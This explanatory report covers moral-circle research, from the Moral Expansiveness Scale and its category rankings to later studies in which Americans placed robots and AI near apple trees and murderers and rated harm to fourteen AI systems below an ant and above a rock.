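# Where robots and AI rank against animals, plants and reviled humans in moral circle tasks

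## What a moral circle task asks, and where people, animals and plants land

The moral circle is the set of beings that a person thinks deserve moral concern. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the phrase in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where the circle is a boundary and only the welfare of the beings inside it counts. Nearly everyone puts family and close friends inside, but people disagree about foreigners, farm animals, forests and criminals. Governments have also taken positions. New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, and Spain moved in 2008 to grant basic rights to great apes.

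Psychologists study the moral circle by giving people a list of entities and asking how much concern each one deserves. The lists usually run from relatives through strangers to animals, plants and landscapes, and some include murderers and terrorists. A few research teams have added artificial entities, including robots, chatbots, self-driving cars, computer programs and simulated brains. Understanding where a robot ranks relative to a chicken, an apple tree or a murderer requires knowing what researchers ask people to do and how they turn the answers into numbers.

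### From ticking to placing

The early tasks took Singer's boundary literally, asking people which entities belonged inside it. In 2009 the psychologist Simon Laham introduced a checklist that gave people a list of entities and the instruction "Please select those that you feel morally obligated to show concern for." Other versions asked them to circle whatever belonged in the moral circle, or to cross out whatever did not. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) gives this wording in a review for the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies and favours the expansion of the moral circle. Among the entities that researchers have studied with the checklist, Pauketat lists pets, farm animals, a baby, a brain-dead person, a robot and a "whole brain emulation", a computer simulation of an entire brain.

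A checklist shows only which entities fall inside the moral circle. Someone who ticks both "my mother" and "a cow" gives them the same mark, although few people would treat them alike. Pizarro, Detweiler-Bedell and Bloom made this objection in 2006, arguing that concern ranges from a duty that overrides everything else to an acknowledgement that something matters a little.

The size of the circle also depends on how the question is framed. Crimston (2018), in *How we decide who and what we care about*, an article for general readers, reports that people who look for reasons to include an entity end up with a smaller circle than people who look for reasons to exclude it. This is probably because people leave entities they are unsure about, such as fish, unmarked, which excludes them when the task is to circle what belongs and includes them when the task is to cross out what doesn't.

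The Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) asks participants to place every entity instead of ticking some, so none is left unmarked. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, wanted to measure both how far a person's concern reaches and how strong it is at each distance. They also wanted a wider list of entities, since earlier tasks had covered only some kinds, such as animals or humans at the edges of life. And they thought real concern should demand something of a person, so they wrote obligation and personal responsibility into the answer options.

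*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz et al., 2019) used a different format, in which participants divided 100 "moral units" among 16 circles, so giving more to one circle left fewer for the others. The MES has no such limit, and a participant may put all 30 entities in the innermost zone.

### The placement task step by step

The participant first reads a short introduction to the idea of moral circles and then the definitions of four zones.

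- **Inner circle (3 points).** These entities deserve the highest concern. The participant has a moral obligation to ensure their welfare and feels personally responsible for how others treat them.
- **Outer circle (2 points).** These deserve moderate concern. The participant still cares about their treatment, but with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- **Fringes (1 point).** These deserve minimal concern, and the participant has no obligation towards them and no responsibility for them.
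- **Outside (0 points).** These deserve no concern at all, and feeling any would be, in the scale's wording, "extreme or nonsensical".

Under the task's definitions, duty extends to the outer circle but not to the fringes. Someone who puts fish at the fringes and someone who puts fish outside therefore agree that they owe fish nothing, but they disagree about whether it makes sense to care about fish.

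The participant then sorts 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, into the four zones. Adding up the points gives a total between 0 and 90. Suppose someone puts three relatives and friends in the inner circle (9 points), twelve other people in the outer circle (24), all twelve animals, plants and landscapes at the fringes (12) and three violent criminals outside (0). The total is 45, almost exactly the average in the first study.

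Someone else could reach 45 by placing fifteen entities in the inner circle and the other fifteen outside. The total therefore describes a person but doesn't show which entities received the points. Ranking the entities requires the average score of each entity or category, on the scale from 0 to 3.

Crimston and colleagues ran six studies in 2016 with 792 usable participants in all. Five used Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The last used 89 first-year psychology students in Australia, with Uluru in place of the Grand Canyon and the Australian prime minister in place of the US president. From the fourth study on, the researchers shortened the instructions and removed the word "sacrifice", because some of their other questions asked about making sacrifices.

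Those other questions tested whether placements mean anything outside the task. In one scenario, a dictator threatens to wipe out a group, and participants say how many of its members would have to die before they would give their own life to save the rest. The groups included people from the participant's home town, ants, redwoods and coral reefs. People with higher MES totals were somewhat more willing to make the sacrifice (the correlation was 0.25 among 289 people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

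The Australian students could join a real letter-writing campaign for the legal personhood of Tommy, a captive chimpanzee. Each extra point on the MES raised the odds of joining by 6% (confidence interval 0% to 11%). Placements therefore predict behavior only weakly, and this evidence is about people's total scores, not where they placed any one entity.

### The short form

Because placing thirty entities is tedious, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, cut the list to ten, one per category. They had 143 Americans complete the full scale, then ran a factor analysis within each category to estimate what the answers had in common and how closely each item followed that common element. They kept the item that followed it most closely. "Murderer" scored slightly higher on this measure than "terrorist" and "child molester", while "family member" scored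 well above "close friend" and "partner/spouse". The resulting scale, the MESx, contains a family member, a citizen of one's country, somebody with different religious beliefs, a charity worker, a mentally challenged individual, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree. The selection also removed some politically divisive entries, such as refugees and national leaders.

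This rule picks the entity that best tracks its category, whether or not that entity's average score is typical of the category. In a new sample of 518 Americans, split at random between the two versions, stigmatised people as a category averaged 1.79 on the full scale and ranked fourth. Their representative on the short form, the mentally challenged individual, averaged 2.21 and ranked second. The murderer averaged 0.71 on the short form, against 0.46 for the three villains together on the full scale. Some of the gap could be because different people answered the two versions, but a category's rank evidently depends in part on who or what represents it.

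The short form also provides the only retest among these studies. Five weeks after the first round, 307 participants did the task again, and their two totals correlated at 0.61, which the researchers call moderate. Individuals' totals can change while the average ranking of the entities stays the same, so rank stability needs separate evidence.

### The usual order

The table lists the ten categories, the entities in the 2016 American list as worded in the scale, and two sets of averages, which run from 0 to 3. The 2016 paper reported each category as the sum of three items, so the table shows those sums divided by three.

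| Category | Entities | Mean, 2016 (117 people) | Mean, 2018 (full scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner/spouse | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, somebody from your neighborhood, co-worker | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Revered people | US president, US soldier, charity worker | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Stigmatised people | homosexual, mentally challenged individual, refugee | 1.78 | 1.79 |
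| Outgroup | foreign citizen, member of opposing political party, somebody with different religious beliefs | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon National Park | 1.18 | 1.36 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Plants | redwood tree, apple tree, rose bush | 0.84 | 1.05 |
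| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The ingroup means people the participant sees as part of their own group, and the outgroup means people who belong to another. Sentience is the capacity to have good and bad experiences, and the researchers themselves classified animals as high or low in it.

Family comes first, then the ingroup, then the other ordinary human categories. Animals, landscapes and plants follow, and villains come last, well below plants. The top and bottom of this order are much firmer than the middle. High-sentience animals (chimpanzees, dolphins and cows) ranked slightly above the environment in 2016 and slightly below it in 2018. Chickens, fish and bees scored only 0.04 above plants in the first study. These differences are tiny compared with the disagreement among the American participants. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers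 spread around their average, was about 0.13 for family and friends in 2016 and about 0.78 for high-sentience animals.

The evidence for the 2016 order is also limited because, although the paper reports six studies, its category averages come from the 117 people in the first. The 2018 figures are better evidence for the broad pattern. There is reason for caution about absolute scores, because the second 2016 study used the same platform, list and instructions as the first, yet the average total was 54 instead of 44. Spread over 30 entities, ten points is a third of a point each, which is more than the gap between outgroup members and high-sentience animals. A difference between 0.9 in one sample and 1.2 in another may therefore reflect only differences in who took part.

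The order only partly follows capacity to feel. Chimpanzees ranked above bees, and bees above rose bushes. But the environment, which includes things that feel nothing, such as canyons, ranked above chickens, fish and bees in both samples. Some participants may have been thinking of the creatures that live in a reef or a forest, which would weaken this exception but not remove it.

Villains are harder to explain, since few people doubt that a murderer can suffer. In their fourth study, Crimston and colleagues asked 91 people how capable each of the 30 entities was of feeling fear and pain. This measured perceived experience, which earlier work had linked to moral patiency, the standing of something that can be wronged. People who attributed more feeling to the entities overall had higher MES totals, but the correlation was only 0.30.

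### Why villains sit at the bottom

Crimston and colleagues interpret the villains' position as a loss of standing, since humans generally get the most concern unless they have done something to forfeit it. The correlations in the first study fit that reading. People who gave more concern to plants also gave more to low-sentience animals (0.66) and to the environment (0.78), as though all three reflected a general willingness to look beyond humans. Concern for villains was almost uncorrelated with concern for plants (0.02) or high-sentience animals (0.03), but it did correlate with concern for the outgroup (0.42). Low scores for a rose bush and a terrorist on the same scale thus appear to come from different judgments.

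The researchers left it to later work to determine whether participants, when judging villains, deny them the capacity for experience or think they deserve punishment for breaking moral rules they were able to follow. The distinction matters for any entity ranked near villains, since participants may put it there because they think it cannot suffer or because they hate it.

The researchers removed participants who scored villains above family or above the ingroup, reasoning that such people had not engaged with the task. This rule can only lower the villains' average, but it cannot have caused them to rank last. The first study excluded nine people in total, some for failing attention checks. Even if all nine had given villains the maximum score and plants zero, villains would have averaged about 0.55 and plants about 0.78.

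### Fringes, outside and last

*The developmental origins of moral concern* (Neldner, Crimston and colleagues, 2018), a study of how children draw the moral boundary, describes villains as "cast out altogether" by adults. But the 2016 average for villains was 0.37, so some placements must have fallen inside the boundary. The share was at least about 12%, the figure if all of those placements were in the inner circle, and it was probably larger.

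In this report, an entity is "at the fringes" if its average score is near 1, which means that people on the whole grant it minimal concern and accept no duty towards it. Plants, at 0.84 and 1.05, are the clearest example. An entity is "outside" if its average is near 0, which means that people on the whole think concern for it makes no sense. Villains, at 0.37 and 0.46, fall between the two but closer to the outside. Averages don't show how divided people are, since a score of 1 results both when everyone chooses the fringes and when a third of participants choose the inner circle and the rest choose outside.

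Group labels can mislead, as a Chinese adaptation of the scale shows. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people to place 18 human entities, then used factor analysis to sort the entities into four groups. The group they named the "fringes of moral concern", which included foreigners, refugees and people of other religions, averaged 1.57, about halfway between the fringes and the outer circle on the placement scale. The group of murderers, terrorists and child molesters averaged 0.18, which can fairly be called "outside".

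An entity's rank depends on what else is on the list, so coming last does not mean that it is outside the moral circle. If the villains were removed from the 2016 list, plants would come last, even though people's concern for them had not changed. On a list of only relatives, one of them would come last with a score close to 3. An entity outside the circle can also rank above others that score lower still.

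### No machines on the original list

The 30 entities in the 2016 scale include no robot, computer or program, and neither do the ten in its short form. The closest category the researchers tried was objects, such as rocks, which they later dropped. Most participants had trouble thinking about the moral standing of an object, and their answers to the different objects were only loosely related. The category's internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to related items move together, was 0.54 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.61 in the first study for the revered category, which they kept. Without the objects, the scale had no inanimate, manufactured thing as a reference point at the bottom.

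In a 2018 article, Crimston treated where robots fall in the moral circle as an open question, and expected the answer to depend on whether people think robots can feel pain, pleasure or fear, whether robots seem human-like or entirely artificial, and whether their needs conflict with ours.

Every finding about where robots and AI stand therefore comes from an adapted list. Researchers had to decide which machines to include, how to describe them, and which people, animals and plants to keep for comparison. Because totals differed so much between two nearly identical American samples, a robot's score is best compared with the scores of other entities in the same study, and only loosely with the 2016 averages.

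## Robots and AI placed in the circle beside trees and murderers

Researchers can easily add machines to a moral circle task by putting more names on the list. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) makes this point in a footnote, after noting that the 2009 checklist and the original MES covered various nonhumans but no artificial entities. Few researchers have done so. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes research on moral concern for AI as relatively sparse. Far more studies examine how people judge the moral choices of machines, such as self-driving cars, than whether people think they can wrong a machine.

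Later researchers cite two projects that put machines on an MES-type list. Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute added "robots" and "AI" to a shortened version of the scale. Joshua Rottman and colleagues included a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car.

### Twelve entities, two of them machines

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) examined which traits and attitudes go with moral concern for AI. The placement task was one of their nine outcome measures. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and excluded 17 who failed an attention check. The remaining 283 had an average age of 34, and 60% were women. They leaned left, averaging 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). About 39% owned a robot or AI device,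 but only 4% worked with one. The questionnaire referred to 2021 as the present, so the answers predate ChatGPT.

Participants first read a definition of "artificial beings" and "robots/AI" as intelligent entities built by humans, such as robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems. The definition covered entities with or without a body, existing now or in the future. Someone who later placed "robots" in a zone could therefore have been thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner or an android that nobody has built.

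The placement task came late in a 19-minute survey. Participants had already answered questions about the threat they saw in robots and their emotions towards AI, and had said how far they agreed with statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Answering these questions first could have led people to place robots further out, to match what they had just agreed to, or further in, because they had begun to take the subject more seriously. Pauketat and Anthis shuffled the scales within each part of the survey, but everyone saw the parts in the same order, so the study can't separate these effects from people's ordinary views.

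The list had twelve entries: a family member, a neighbor, somebody of a different religion, a charity worker, a refugee, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a chicken, an apple tree, a coral reef, robots, and AI. The ten entries that are not machines each represent one of the ten categories of the full MES. The 2018 short form also uses one entity per category, but Pauketat and Anthis chose their own and only five of the ten match, so scores on the two lists are not directly comparable.

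Totals across the twelve entities could run from 0 to 36. The average was 17.29 (standard deviation 4.78), or 1.44 per entity, roughly midway between the fringes and the outer circle. Because only two of the entities are machines, the total mostly measures concern for people, animals and plants.

### Further out than the apple tree

The article reports no average for robots, AI or any other single entity, and refers readers to an online supplement for further descriptive statistics. The order comes from *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a later study in which people rated 26 entities. In reviewing earlier work, Ladak and colleagues write that participants in the original study placed "artificial intelligence" and "robots" at the fringes of the moral circle, further from the middle than apple trees and murderers. Their summary shares an author, Anthis,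 with the original study. It gives the order but not the distances, so a gap could be 0.05 points or 0.5.

In the 2016 and 2018 American samples, villains ranked last and plants second to last. If the Prolific participants ranked the familiar entities in the usual order, robots and AI took the last two of the twelve places, behind the chicken, the chimpanzee and the coral reef as well. Ladak and colleagues don't state this, but it is a fairly safe inference. It would be wrong only if some other entity scored lower than both the apple tree and the murderer, and no category ranked below plants and villains in the earlier samples.

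It is less clear whether robots and AI belong at the fringes or outside. Villains, including the murderer on the short form, averaged between 0.37 and 0.71 in the earlier samples. If the murderer scored in that range here, robots and AI averaged below about 0.7 and quite possibly below 0.5, which is closer to the outside. Ladak and colleagues describe the moral circle as the boundary around moral patients, so they may simply mean that machines are close to that boundary. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* makes a stronger claim, that people "routinely exclude AIs from the moral circle" even though they express some concern for the welfare and rights of AI.

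The published total can't settle the matter. If the ten familiar entities received their categories' 2018 averages, they would total 15.5 points, leaving about 1.8 for robots and AI together, or 0.9 each. The 2016 averages would leave almost 1.3 each. Both results put machines well above villains, which contradicts the published order. Most likely, the Prolific participants were more generous to people, animals and plants than the earlier samples were. The two 2016 samples differed by about a third of a point per entity. Across ten entities, a gap that size comes to 3.3 points, more than either estimate leaves for the two machines combined.

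Robots' rank below murderers also depends on which villains the task includes. A murderer can still receive some moral concern as a human being, but a terrorist or a child molester might have scored below the robots.

### Robots go with trees, murderers go with people

The study has clearer evidence on which placements go together. Pauketat and Anthis ran a factor analysis on the twelve placements and the survey's questions about AI to find sets of answers that rise and fall together. They tried one to six factors, and six fitted best. Three of the six involve the placements. One, which they named "comfortable expansion", covers most of the people and animals, and another, "novel expansion", covers apple trees, robots and AI. The third, "practical consideration", consists mainly of questions about fairness towards AI, policies that would protect it and willingness to campaign for it.

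The table lists loadings, which measure how strongly each placement is related to each factor. A loading near 0 means almost no relationship, and Pauketat and Anthis highlighted loadings of 0.35 or more.

| Entity | Comfortable expansion | Novel expansion | Practical consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 0.13 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Neighbor | 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Somebody of a different religion | 0.78 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
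| Charity worker | 0.70 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Refugee | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Murderer | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Chicken | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Apple tree | 0.28 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Coral reef | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| AI | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

People who gave more concern to neighbors and refugees also tended to give more to murderers, but this did little to predict how they treated robots. Where they placed the apple tree was a better predictor. This agrees with the 2016 finding that concern for plants was almost unrelated to concern for villains. A robot and a murderer may rank close together near the edge of the circle even though different people include them.

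Robots and apple trees don't seem to share a factor merely because both score low and vary only among the few people who use the outer zones generously. Murderers score low too, but they follow the human factor. The evidence for the grouping is still thin because robots only just reach the 0.35 threshold, the analysis was exploratory, and the coral reef follows neither factor closely.

Robots and AI load on practical consideration about as strongly as on novel expansion. Participants who placed machines closer to the center of the moral circle also tended to support protective policies and to say that fairness applies to artificial beings. This suggests that when people gave a robot a point or two, the rating reflected some actual moral concern.

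### Substratism and other predictors

Pauketat and Anthis also tested what predicts moral concern for AI. One main candidate was substratism, a prejudice against AI because it is made of nonliving material such as silicon. Pauketat had earlier compared substratism with speciesism, which ranks beings by species. Participants answered six items on substratism, including the statement quoted above that artificial beings always count for less.

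The other candidates ranged from personality traits to feelings about robots. Techno-animism is the belief that technology can have something like a spirit or life force. Global citizenship is the sense of belonging to and being responsible for the whole world. Construal level is how abstractly or concretely people describe actions, such as whether they call eating "getting nutrition" or "chewing and swallowing".

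The researchers added these predictors in groups, starting with demographics and ending with emotions, to see how much each group improved the prediction. The table gives the results for three outcomes. Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations the outcome shifts when the predictor rises by one standard deviation, controlling for predictors in the same and earlier groups. The moral exclusion scale measures how far people reject the idea that fairness applies to artificial beings, so a positive coefficient there means less concern for AI. In the other two columns, it means more total concern or more perceived mind.

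| Predictor | MES total | Moral exclusion of AI | Mind perceived in future AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | −0.18 | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | 0.07 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| Techno-animism | 0.02 | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | 0.08 | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| Global citizenship | 0.23 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Construal level (abstract) | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Variance that all predictors explain | 17% | 70% | 44% |

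Substratism, science fiction fandom, techno-animism and positive emotions were the strongest and most consistent predictors across the study as a whole. In the placement task, however, the last three barely predicted the MES total, and the effect of substratism was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. People with higher totals were more likely to see themselves as global citizens and to think abstractly, traits that have little to do with machines.

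This is probably because a substratist has no particular reason to give less concern to ten of the twelve entities on the list, such as a neighbor or a chimpanzee. Substratism may well predict where someone places a robot, but the article's regression covers only the total, which can't show that.

The strong link between substratism and moral exclusion also deserves some skepticism, because the questions partly measure the same attitude. Agreeing that artificial beings always count for less than humans is close to disagreeing that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings. The result for science fiction fans is more informative, since statements such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" have no moral content. But it doesn't show that science fiction makes people care about robots, because people who already find robots sympathetic may be drawn to science fiction.

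Several predictors were weaker than the researchers expected. Feeling threatened by robots, whether over jobs and resources or over what makes humans distinctive, had no consistent effect. A general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things predicted only how much mind people saw in current AI and how much they valued its feelings. Political views had no detectable effect on the MES total. More conservative participants excluded AI slightly more, but this narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the mostly liberal sample made a political difference hard to detect.

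### Present and future machines

Participants' answers to the survey's other questions may reflect their thinking when they placed "robots" and "AI". They rated whether the feelings of artificial beings are worth the same as human feelings, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (definitely). The average was 1.92 for the artificial beings of 2021 and 3.15 for those of the future. Participants rated the mental capacities of current AI at 36 out of 100 and those of future AI at 55.

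The placement task didn't specify current or future machines, and the definition at the start of the survey covered both. Two participants could therefore have placed robots differently because one imagined a present-day robot and the other a future one, even if they agreed about every actual machine. If the 2021 participants had placed current and future robots separately, the future ones would probably have ranked higher. Pauketat and Anthis recommend that researchers specify which they mean.

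Participants were also divided. When Pauketat and Anthis grouped them by their answers, 63 saw more mind in AI, felt warmly towards it and supported rights for it, while 110 took the opposite view and another 110 fell in between. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, since one statistical method suggested two groups and another suggested eight, and the researchers describe a gradient. But views varied enough that robots could have a low average even if a sizeable minority granted them real concern.

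Attitudes towards AI differed by age, but totals on the MES placement task did not differ significantly. Generation Z, then aged 18 to 25, averaged 3.61 when rating the worth of future machines' feelings, compared with 1.84 among Boomers, aged 58 and over. The two groups' MES totals were 17.65 and 15.86. The sample included only 22 Boomers, so the study could easily have missed a modest gap. Even a large difference in how the generations place robots would change the total only slightly.

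### A supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car

Ladak and colleagues also cite *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021), which reports three studies with a total of 985 participants from the United States. Participants placed each of the three machines they rated at the fringes of the moral circle. Ladak and colleagues describe this result as similar to Pauketat and Anthis's, but give no averages for the machines and don't compare them with trees or murderers.

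Machines were a side issue in this project, which mainly studied people who disagree on whether nature or other humans come first. The researchers noted that a total score can hide such disagreements, since someone who puts forests above refugees can get the same total as someone who does the reverse. Rottman and colleagues called people who value animals and ecosystems above marginalized or stigmatized humans "tree-huggers", and people who do the opposite "human-lovers".

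Over a third of participants valued nature above human outgroups. These tree-huggers gave the same total amount of concern as human-lovers. Rottman and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people often treat moral value as limited, so giving more to a forest means giving less to somebody else. The equal totals are more interesting because the MES itself imposes no such limit.

Tree-huggers also attributed relatively more mental capacity to animals, and relatively less to members of outgroups, than the other group did. A survey of this kind can't show whether seeing minds in dolphins leads people to care about them or the reverse.

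On average, Americans place outgroup members above animals and landscapes, but a large minority reverses that order, so the average ranking describes the sample better than it describes any one person in it. The same could be true of machines. Someone who readily sees minds in animals might also see them in robots, or might value nature precisely because nobody manufactured it. A self-driving car's average position can't distinguish between people with these different views.

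Some people outside the United States also prefer nature to human outgroups. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues reanalysed 42 student samples with 7,443 people and 86 nationally representative samples with 640,178 people from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. At least 25% of participants in each set of data reported valuing nature more than humans. The preprint, *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, reported that about 35% preferred humans to nature, which leaves up to two-fifths with no clear preference. The share preferring nature is somewhat lower than in the American studies, but this may be because the surveys asked different questions.

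### What each list can compare

Pauketat and Anthis asked about robots and AI as whole classes, while Rottman's team named particular kinds of machine. Participants given a broad label may each imagine something different. Participants given a particular machine may judge it by its job, placing a self-driving car at the fringes because they think of it as a vehicle. All three of Rottman's machines were reportedly placed in the same zone, which suggests that the wording matters less than one might fear, at least among machines without faces or feelings.

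Other kinds of machine might rank differently. Ladak and colleagues describe a survey where people gave the most moral concern to digital copies of human brains and to human-like robots, and the least to AI characters in video games. Pauketat and Anthis included digital brain copies in their definition but not among the twelve entities, so the low position of "robots" and "AI" may not apply to them.

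The comparisons with nature are also uneven. Pauketat and Anthis's list includes a chimpanzee (thought to be highly sentient), a chicken (thought to be less so), a plant and a coral reef. The published order directly compares the machines only with the plant, which ranked above them. Their rank below the chimpanzee, chicken and coral reef is inferred from earlier samples. Ladak and colleagues report that Rottman's study placed machines at the fringes of the moral circle, where plants usually score, which fits a tie with plants just as well as a lower rank for machines.

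Robots and AI were the only manufactured things on the twelve-item list, so the task can't show whether people rank a robot above a rock or a toaster. Neither study lists a chatbot among its machines.

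## How wrong it is to harm 14 AI systems, compared with a rock, an ant and a person

Ladak and colleagues included objects and chatbots, which the placement studies left out. They asked about three chatbots, eleven other named AI systems, a rock, a plate and a hard drive, along with animals, humans, a river and a corporation. Participants rated how wrong it would be to harm each one, from 0 to 100, rather than sorting them into the zones of a moral circle.

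### Twenty-six entities, one page each

The researchers recruited 1,108 Americans through Prolific and excluded everyone who failed any of four attention checks, which left 975. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. The average age was 45, eleven years higher than in the 2021 survey that ranked robots next to apple trees.

Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, drawn at random. Every entity had its own page with a name, a picture and a two-sentence description. The ant's description mentions that ants build nests together and defend their colony, and Roomba's mentions that this robot vacuum cleaner finds its way around furniture. Participants then answered eight questions about the entity, two on each of four qualities, on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). The score for each quality is the average of its two answers.

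| Quality | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Moral patiency | "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?" and how far it deserves "to be treated with moral concern" |
| Moral agency | How wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome |
| Perceived experience | How far the entity can feel physical or emotional pain, and physical or emotional pleasure |
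| Perceived agency | How far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control |

The MES measures what participants see as their own obligations, whereas the moral patiency questions measure how wrong they think harm would be, whoever does it. The order comes from comparing group averages, because no participant ranked all 26 entities and only about a quarter would have seen both ChatGPT and the rock.

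### Above the rock, below the ant

On moral patiency, every AI scored above the rock and below the ant, the lowest-scoring animal. The article gives exact averages only for the highest and lowest entities and shows the rest in charts, so the table groups the others by statistically significant differences.

| Entities, from highest to lowest moral patiency | Mean | Widest possible 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
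| Adult human | 95.39 | 93.5 to 97.3 |
| Toddler, chimpanzee, cat, chicken, crab, ant, river, corporation (in no particular order) | above every AI | |
| Jennie, a robot puppy designed for companionship | 35.92 | 31.7 to 40.2 |
| Sophia, a humanoid robot | | |
| Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving car | | |
| The chatbots ChatGPT, Replika (for companionship) and Wysa (for mental health) | | |
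| AgentGPT (a program that carries out tasks), the image generator DALL-E, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Cicero | | |
| Roomba | 18.41 | 15.0 to 21.9 |
| Hard drive, plate | | |
| Rock | 11.74 | 8.9 to 14.6 |

The intervals are based on about 487 ratings per entity and assume that people disagreed as much as a scale of 0 to 100 allows, so the true intervals are narrower. Even these wider intervals don't overlap for Roomba and the rock, so the gap between them, though only 6.7 points, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

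The AIs cover a narrow part of the scale. Roomba lies 8% of the way from the rock to the adult human, and Jennie 29%. The rock scored above zero, perhaps because some people think damaging nature is slightly wrong, or perhaps because some moved the slider without much thought. A score of 18 therefore means less than it seems to, and an AI's distance from the rock is a better guide to how wrong people think it is to harm it than its distance from zero.

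Ladak and colleagues sorted the gaps by effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. They called a gap medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8. Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the car scored above all three objects by at least a medium gap. The other ten AIs did so by at least a small gap, except that Roomba's score was not significantly different from the hard drive's. All fourteen AIs therefore scored reliably above the rock.

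Harming any of the fourteen AIs was rated less wrong than harming an ant. The gap was large for twelve of them and medium for Jennie and Sophia. Earlier research found that ants receive close to the least moral concern of any animal, so an AI could match the ant and still receive little moral concern.

All four of the highest-scoring AIs have physical bodies, and the researchers suggest that a body, particularly a human-like one, may add to moral patiency. But Roomba also has a body, and it came last. Jennie was described as giving emotional support and responding to touch with lifelike movements and facial expressions, while Roomba's description was about floors. Jennie's lifelike appearance and social purpose may explain its score better than its body does, but the study didn't vary these features separately, so their effects can't be separated.

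### The river, the corporation and the missing plants

The river and the corporation both scored much higher on moral patiency than every AI. Ladak and colleagues describe the river's score as high, the corporation's as moderate, the AIs' as low and the objects' as very low. The river's position is consistent with the MES results, in which reefs, forests and canyons ranked well above villains and sometimes above chickens, fish and bees.

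It is less clear whether the corporation ranks above or below the ant. The researchers' summary puts the corporation below the animals, whose scores they call high to very high. But Jennie and Sophia scored below the corporation by a large gap and below the ant by a medium one, which suggests that the corporation ranks above the ant.

People can think it is wrong to harm a river or a company without thinking it has feelings. Participants rated the river very low on perceived experience, slightly below Jennie, yet thought harming it was much worse. The most likely reason is that poisoning a river harms the animals that live in it and the people who drink from it, and the river's description mentions fresh water and ecosystems. Ruining a company likewise harms its workers and owners.

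The same problem affects the machines. Someone who smashes a Tesla damages another person's expensive property and may injure whoever is inside. A participant could call that very wrong without thinking the car has moral patiency, meaning that the car itself can be wronged. Ladak and colleagues ran a further analysis and concluded that concern for owners, operators or developers probably doesn't explain their findings, but they accept that two questions can't fully separate concern for those people from concern for the AI.

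The list contains no plant, so the study doesn't test the earlier finding that robots rank below apple trees. The river is the only natural entity on the list that isn't an animal or a rock, and people may value it unusually highly because they depend on rivers in a way they don't on rose bushes.

### Feeling as much as a rock does

Participants gave the AIs even lower scores for perceived experience, from 4.86 for Roomba to 16.87 for Jennie. The plate scored lowest, at 3.64, and the adult human highest, at 96.93. The scores for ChatGPT, AgentGPT and Siri did not differ significantly from those for the rock or the hard drive. Replika, described as offering "empathic interactions", scored a little higher. Jennie scored higher than every object and the river, but far lower than the ant.

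The distinction between perceived experience and perceived agency goes back to Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They showed visitors to a website pairs drawn from thirteen characters, including a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, God and the visitor. One was Kismet, a robot they described as "sociable" and able to respond to people through gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling sounds. Another was Delores Gleitman, who had recently died at 65, and they asked participants to judge her by their own beliefs about the dead.

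Each survey covered a single mental capacity, such as pain or planning. Participants compared two characters at a time, marking on a five-point scale which had more of the capacity or whether both had it equally. Every character was compared with each of the twelve others, for a total of 78 pairs. The researchers averaged each character's results for each of 18 capacities, then used factor analysis to group the capacities.

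Two groups of capacities emerged. Hunger (with a loading of 0.97), fear (0.93) and pain (0.89) formed one, which Gray and colleagues called experience. Self-control (0.97), morality (0.93) and memory (0.91) formed the other, which they called agency. Some capacities didn't fall clearly into either group, such as consciousness, which loaded on experience at 0.71 and on agency at 0.69.

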